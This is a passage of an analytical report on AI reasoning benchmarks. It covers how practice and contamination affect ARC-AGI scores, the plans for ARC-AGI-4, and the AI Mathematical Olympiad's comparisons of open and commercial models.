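Kamradt is right that two games are too few to show a pattern. The difference in overall gains is better evidence, but ARC-AGI-3's squared scoring makes improvements look larger, so Opus 5's score could have risen less on Witness even if its play had improved equally on both. The tie with Fable 5 is harder to dismiss, because squaring can widen a gap between two models but can't create one. The results fit a real improvement in reasoning plus some practice on this kind of game.

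### Practice, transfer and performance elsewhere

People learn by practice too, as defenders of the scores can point out. The 407 participants in the San Diego study attempted an average of 33 puzzles each, so they were no longer new to the format by the end of a session. But by Chollet's definition, a model that needs a million puzzles to reach the score a person reaches after a few dozen is far less intelligent, even though the two have the same skill.

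Solving an unseen puzzle of a familiar kind is also a form of transfer. Mondorf and colleagues found signs of it in Qwen3.5-27B. They recorded the model's internal state after it read each puzzle's demonstrations, then compared these states across puzzles. The states for two puzzles with the same action, such as moving an object, were closer together than those for two puzzles with different actions 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was still 72% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike, so the model grouped puzzles by what happens in them, not just by appearance. The team has not shown that the model uses this grouping to find its answers.

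The more the hidden tasks differ from the practice material, the more transfer a high score requires. Chollet's 2019 paper set a demanding standard, under which a system must handle situations that neither it nor its developers have met before. A model trained on a million imitation puzzles does not meet that standard on ARC-AGI-2, even if every hidden puzzle is new to it, because its developers knew what kind of test to expect.

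The strongest reply is that high ARC scores have come with better performance elsewhere. According to the April paper on ARC-AGI-3, progress on ARC-AGI-2 coincided with coding agents becoming useful products. In a smaller example, no model had finished the dungeon in a writer's homemade text-adventure game until Opus 5 did in August 2026, according to derekjames, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*. However, the writer had adjusted the software around the model the night before.

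This evidence makes it unlikely that the gains came only from practice on ARC. But it can't show how much practice contributed to any particular score, because companies improve general reasoning and practise on benchmarks in the same months. ARC scores also don't always match reasoning ability elsewhere. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, but the model scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 under the official settings. In the other direction, Inkling 2 Small scored high on ARC-AGI-2 and very low on ARC-AGI-3, as one would expect of a model that had practised on static puzzles but not on games.

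When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet said any rapid improvement on it would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. In September, after GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score, ARC Prize called the model "meaningful progress towards generalization" and a noticeable step up in what AI can do, but said it was not AGI.

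### Keeping the hidden games unlike the public ones

ARC Prize concluded from the Gemini trace that if a benchmark's public and hidden tasks are alike, training on enough public-style tasks will prepare a model for the hidden ones, so designers should make the hidden tasks different. ARC-AGI-3 reversed the old proportions, with more than four hidden games for every public one, and the hidden games use many mechanics that don't appear in the public ones. Each game has a four-character code instead of a descriptive title, which might reveal its goal.

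The foundation also wants to keep two kinds of overfitting out of its official ranking. Task-specific overfitting means using knowledge of the public games to prepare a system, then testing it on those games. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing a system for ARC-AGI-3 in general, for example by training it on synthetic games that resemble the real ones. ARC Prize can refuse software written for its games, but it can't inspect a company's training data, so its only defense against training on lookalike games is that the hidden games' mechanics differ from the public ones.

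Tests also need to stay secret. Lukas Donkers of ARC Prize told Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that if the private games leaked, AI companies could train on them. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with PotARCin and ConceptARC at Scale, which have released their new puzzles. This lets others check the results, but it also lets future models train on the puzzles. A generator helps because it can produce fresh puzzles for every test, though a model can also practise on the generator's output.

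Commercial models have passed 85% sooner with each new ARC-AGI format, taking about five years on ARC-AGI-1, less than 15 months on ARC-AGI-2, and about six months on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider adapter. Faster general progress would produce this pattern, but so would companies learning to start practising as soon as a new format appeared.

### Plans for ARC-AGI-4

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, the foundation had already begun work on a fourth version and planned a fifth. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports that the foundation intended to release one version a year for two years if AI progress justified it, but had not committed to dates. The planned launch of ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 fits that schedule.

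In its September post, ARC Prize says the games' fixed rules and closed goals give each one a definite way to win, which real problems often lack. For the next generation of its benchmark, it is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI.

ARC-AGI-4's tasks are meant to require ideas nobody has had yet. Such tasks would resist contamination far better than puzzles do, because no training set contains the answers, but they would also be much harder to score. The loop that threatens ARC-AGI-1 and 2 works because a program can check every answer, and contests rely on the same kind of checking to rank thousands of entries. If no program could check the answers, a benchmark would need human judges or some measurable result, such as how much faster a piece of software runs, and companies could practise against that measure too.

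Open-ended tasks would also change how the ARC series compares AI with people. Every ARC benchmark so far has consisted of tasks that ordinary people can do, and Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Few people produce an original idea on request, so a test of innovation would need either a different human baseline or no baseline at all.

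## The AI Mathematical Olympiad prizes: open and commercial models on the same problems

On ARC-AGI-2, the open entries began far behind the commercial models and nearly caught up once better open models appeared. That pattern could be specific to coloured-grid puzzles, and a contest in another subject can show whether it is more general. The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) prize, a $10 million fund backed by the trading firm XTX Markets, has held three rounds on Kaggle since 2024, each with problems in the style of school mathematics olympiads. Its organisers have also run commercial and open models on the contest's own problems.

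Some people have been involved in both contests. Ivan Sorokin, one of the two members of the NVARC team, was also on the team that won AIMO's second round. Simon Frieder, who helped Chen build the winning ARC-AGI-2 entry of 2026, is listed first among the organisers of AIMO's second and third rounds.

### New problems with whole-number answers

Each of the last two rounds had 110 problems. The organisers published 10 as samples, used 50 for the live standings and kept 50 for the final ranking. Every answer is a whole number, so a program can mark it. In the third round the answers ranged from 0 to 99,999, so a blind guess had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right.

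An entry runs offline for at most five hours. It receives the problems one at a time in random order, so it has to divide its time among them without information about how hard the remaining ones are.

The organisers commission new problems for every round, so neither the entrants nor the companies whose models they downloaded could have found the solutions online. This matters because familiar mathematics tests had stopped being informative. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a published contest, OpenAI measured a score of 97.9% for its open model gpt-oss-120b, about the same as o3's 98.4%. On the third AIMO round, the same model averaged 79%. The AIMO problems are harder and the contest limits computing time, so memorised answers explain at most part of the difference.

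Entrants can practice the format even when the problems are new. The winners of the first two rounds trained their models on hundreds of thousands of old olympiad problems, much as ARC entrants train on synthetic puzzles.

### One recipe, three rounds

The problems became harder each year. For the second round, the organisers raised the level to national olympiads and called the problems "AI hard", meaning that brute-force calculation and guesswork should not be enough to solve them (announcement quoted in Rute, 2024, *2nd AIMO Progress Prize*). The third round reached the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world contest for school students.

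| Round | Level of the problems | Top score | Answers generated per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Below national olympiad | 29/50 (Numina) | 48 |
| 2025 | National olympiad | 34/50 (NemoSkills, from Nvidia) | 12 to 16 |
| 2026 | National olympiad to IMO | 46/50 (top of the leaderboard) | 8, in one entry that scored 42 |

The scores therefore understate the improvement. Most come from *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), a study by a third-round entrant. It lists 64 answers per problem for Nvidia's 2025 entry, but Nvidia generated that many in laboratory tests, and its contest program generated far fewer.

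Numina placed first among 1,161 teams in 2024 and won $131,072, according to PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024). Its win also established a method of training an open model on worked solutions, letting it run Python code for calculations, and having it solve each problem many times and submit the most common answer.

Voting works when wrong attempts disagree with each other. If a model gets a problem right in 30% of attempts and its wrong attempts all give different numbers, the right answer appears at least twice in eight attempts, and so wins the vote, about three times in four. But if 40% of attempts give the same wrong number, a vote among 100 attempts is right only about one time in nine. Using more computing power then gives a worse result than a single attempt, which is still right 30% of the time.

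### What Nvidia added in 2025

*AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger version of the first part of the recipe. The team collected 540,000 problems from the Art of Problem Solving forums, where olympiad students discuss mathematics. Almost half were proof problems, which a language model rewrote as questions with an answer. Two strong open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, then wrote 5.2 million solutions, and the team kept the 3.2 million that reached the expected answer.

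Adding code was harder because the reasoning models didn't use Python when asked. The team instead generated solutions with a model that had been trained on only a little reasoning data and still followed instructions. They then discarded solutions in which the code merely repeated easy steps, which left 15,000 examples.

The contest entry was an early version of this work, a model with 14 billion weights. Nvidia trained it on 2.2 million worked solutions and then briefly on the 15,000 examples with code. The best model was a weighted average of the weights from before the second stage (30%) and after it (70%). In tests on recent American contests, with answers chosen by a vote among 16 attempts, the model solved 62.9% of problems before the code training, 66.8% after it and 69.1% with the averaged weights. The averaged model also wrote shorter solutions.

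Shorter solutions mattered because the program allotted 350 seconds to each problem, plus any time saved on earlier ones. On the contest's four L4 chips, the unoptimised model produced 210 tokens a second. At an average of about 12,500 tokens per solution, that is enough for six attempts in 350 seconds. Storing the weights at lower precision and adding a small helper model that guesses the next few tokens raised the speed to 554 tokens a second, enough for about 15. The program also stopped early when the first four or five answers agreed.

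Nvidia's team had better models by the end of the contest but could not get a higher score with them. The newer models wrote about 10% more tokens per solution, which disrupted the team's time plan. The team could submit only once a day, and with only 50 problems, luck affected the score enough to make it hard to tell which changes had helped.

### The 2026 round: a downloaded model almost suffices

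By the third round, much of Nvidia's preparation was unnecessary. *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025), a forum thread from 1 December, reports that the live standings already showed a score of 38, four more than the previous winner scored on easier problems. The organisers had also upgraded the hardware to a single H100 chip, which has enough memory to run gpt-oss-120b.

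Nitarach ran that model without further training. It attempted each problem eight times in parallel, with Python available, and stopped when four attempts gave the same answer. Over 21 runs with the same setup, it averaged 39.3 out of 50, with scores ranging from 34 to 42.

Efforts to improve on this baseline mostly failed. Nitarach gave some of the eight attempts different instructions, such as starting from small cases or working backwards, in the hope that they would make different mistakes. These mixtures scored 38 to 40. An instruction to write code first scored 41, but two repeat runs scored 38 and 34. Changing the model had a much bigger effect. The smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0 with eight attempts, and increasing the number to 32 lowered its score to 26 because each attempt had less time.

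Training on worked solutions also helped little. A team from Sakana AI trained gpt-oss-120b on 22,287 solutions that stronger open models had written for hard problems. *SOTAのさらに先へ* (Yoshihara, 2026) reports that, on 285 test problems, the share solved by a vote among eight attempts rose from 77.9% to 78.6%, or about two problems. But the share for which at least one of 16 attempts was right fell from 92.3% to 90.9%. Training made the model slightly more consistent but did not enable it to solve new problems. The entry scored 43 in the live standings and 41.5 in the final ranking, for which the organisers ran each submission twice and averaged the scores.

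That remedy for luck only partly worked. In the talk *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*, Nakago (2026), another member of the Sakana team, argues that prizes went to programs with erratic scores. If 200 teams submit a program that usually scores below a steadier one but varies more, a few will get lucky and finish at the top. The order of the problems was one source of luck, because a program that got several hard ones early could run short of time. The top score in a contest like this is therefore a poor estimate of how good the best method is, and the average of 21 runs is more reliable.

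Nobody reached 47, the score that would have won about $1.5 million.

### o3 on the second round's problems

In March 2025 the AIMO organisers and OpenAI ran o3, which had drawn wide attention for its ARC results three months earlier, on the second round's problems. According to Nitarach, commercial models solved all 50 "with sufficient compute", while the best open entry on Kaggle solved 34. The organisers' heading for their own account said that the gap between commercial and open models was shrinking.

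A gap of 16 problems is far too large to be luck, since the standard error of a score of 34 out of 50 is a little over three problems. But the score of 50 shows only what was possible with enough computing power. Nitarach's one-line summary omits the price, the breakdown by compute setting, and whether a right answer had to be the model's first choice.

This design avoids two weaknesses of the ARC comparisons. On ARC-AGI-2, commercial and open systems were tested on different hidden sets, but here they were given the same problems. Because the organisers wrote these problems for the contest, they should not have appeared in the training data of either OpenAI's model or the open models. Sending the problems to OpenAI did not compromise the third round, which used new ones.

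The comparison still did not control for computing power. A contest entry had six minutes per problem on four L4 chips, which comes to 42 cents a problem at ARC Prize's rate for those chips. OpenAI's run had no such limit. The 16-problem gap therefore reflects at least two advantages, a better model and more computing time, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. It also leaves out the cost of training, which OpenAI has not published. One bias favored Nvidia, which had tuned its entry to this exact format, whereas o3 was a general model.

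### The organisers' test of open models in 2026

To separate the effect of the model from that of the time limit, the organisers of the third round gave the open model gpt-oss-120b far more attempts than the contest allowed. Nitarach reports that with 20 attempts per problem, it found the right answer at least once for about 45.5 (43 to 48) of the 50 final problems. With 100 attempts, it did so for about 49. Across the live and final sets together, it found the right answer to all but one problem.

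These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt was right. They are not contest scores, because an entrant cannot see which attempt was right. Nitarach's program averaged 39.3 per run, about six problems fewer than the 20-attempt figure. On those problems, the model either ran out of attempts or found the right answer but a different answer won the vote.

Choosing among answers is harder here than on ARC because the problems include no demonstrations to test them on. A model can also guess a whole number from a pattern in small cases without a valid argument. Nakago calls such tasks "easy to guess, hard to verify". Moshkov and colleagues developed GenSelect as an alternative to voting. It shows a model summaries of up to 16 solutions and asks it to pick the best. On problems from Harvard-MIT tournaments, their final 14-billion-weight model scored 72.4% with GenSelect, up from 70.9%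 with voting. On AIME 2025, it scored 76.7% with either method. They ran out of time to use GenSelect in the contest.

The organisers' two experiments suggest that open models were roughly half a year behind on this kind of problem. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, five months after the o3 test, and with enough attempts it could answer nearly all of a harder set. The estimate is loose because the problems differ and allowing 100 attempts with a perfect judge is generous to the open model, but it is close to the two to five months by which Chen's entry trailed the commercial models on ARC-AGI-2. In both contests the open entries improved mainly because a company, OpenAI in the case of AIMO, released a better model.

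### Beyond whole-number answers

By mid-2026, olympiad problems barely distinguished the leading models. NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reports that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu earned full marks from the IMO's graders in July, a score only seven of 666 human contestants achieved. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the same problems to four other models and reported full marks for all of them, including Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

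These problems require written proofs, so a system cannot choose an answer by voting and needs another way to judge its own work. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Nvidia's method. Three versions of its open Nemotron model propose proofs, a panel of models scores and criticises each one, and the next round revises the most promising. This repeats until the whole panel accepts a proof, or for at most eight rounds. It is a refinement loop that uses criticism from other models in place of ARC's demonstrations.

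Software that has models solve, review and verify over several sessions helps open models more than commercial ones. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) compared Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the 2026 olympiads in mathematics, informatics, physics and chemistry. In OpenAI's ordinary coding agent, the open models trailed on most contests. With the added software, Kimi K3 earned full marks in three of the four and came close to GPT-5.6 in chemistry.

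The results were very different on research mathematics. In October 2026 First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, gave five AI systems 24 hours to solve ten research problems with known but unpublished solutions. Thirty experts graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that uses Astra over several rounds of work, solved nine for $1,888. The system built on the open model Kimi K3 cost about $2,000 and solved none. The reviewers judged it weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading commercial model of December 2025, which puts it at least ten months behind the leading commercial models.

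Ten problems and one open system are a small sample. A system that could solve a quarter of such problems would fail all ten about one time in 18. A better harness might also have helped Kimi K3. But the contrast matches the ARC results in 2026, where DeepSeek's open model was much closer to commercial models on the static puzzles than on the games. Open models catch up fastest on formats with many public examples to practise on and answers a program can mark.

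*AIMO Remarks*, a talk at the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, reported that open models were quickly closing the gap with commercial models where researchers agreed on what to test, and that elsewhere both kinds had similar limitations. First Proof's results suggest that the second finding is out of date, because commercial systems have since moved well ahead on research problems.

The AIMO organisers have adopted a stricter definition of "open". In June 2026, AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest with six IMO-style problems and expert grading of proofs, limited to models from the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus families, whose developers publish their training data as well as their weights. Entrants cannot use strong models such as gpt-oss or Kimi, and anyone can search the training data for problems that resemble the test.
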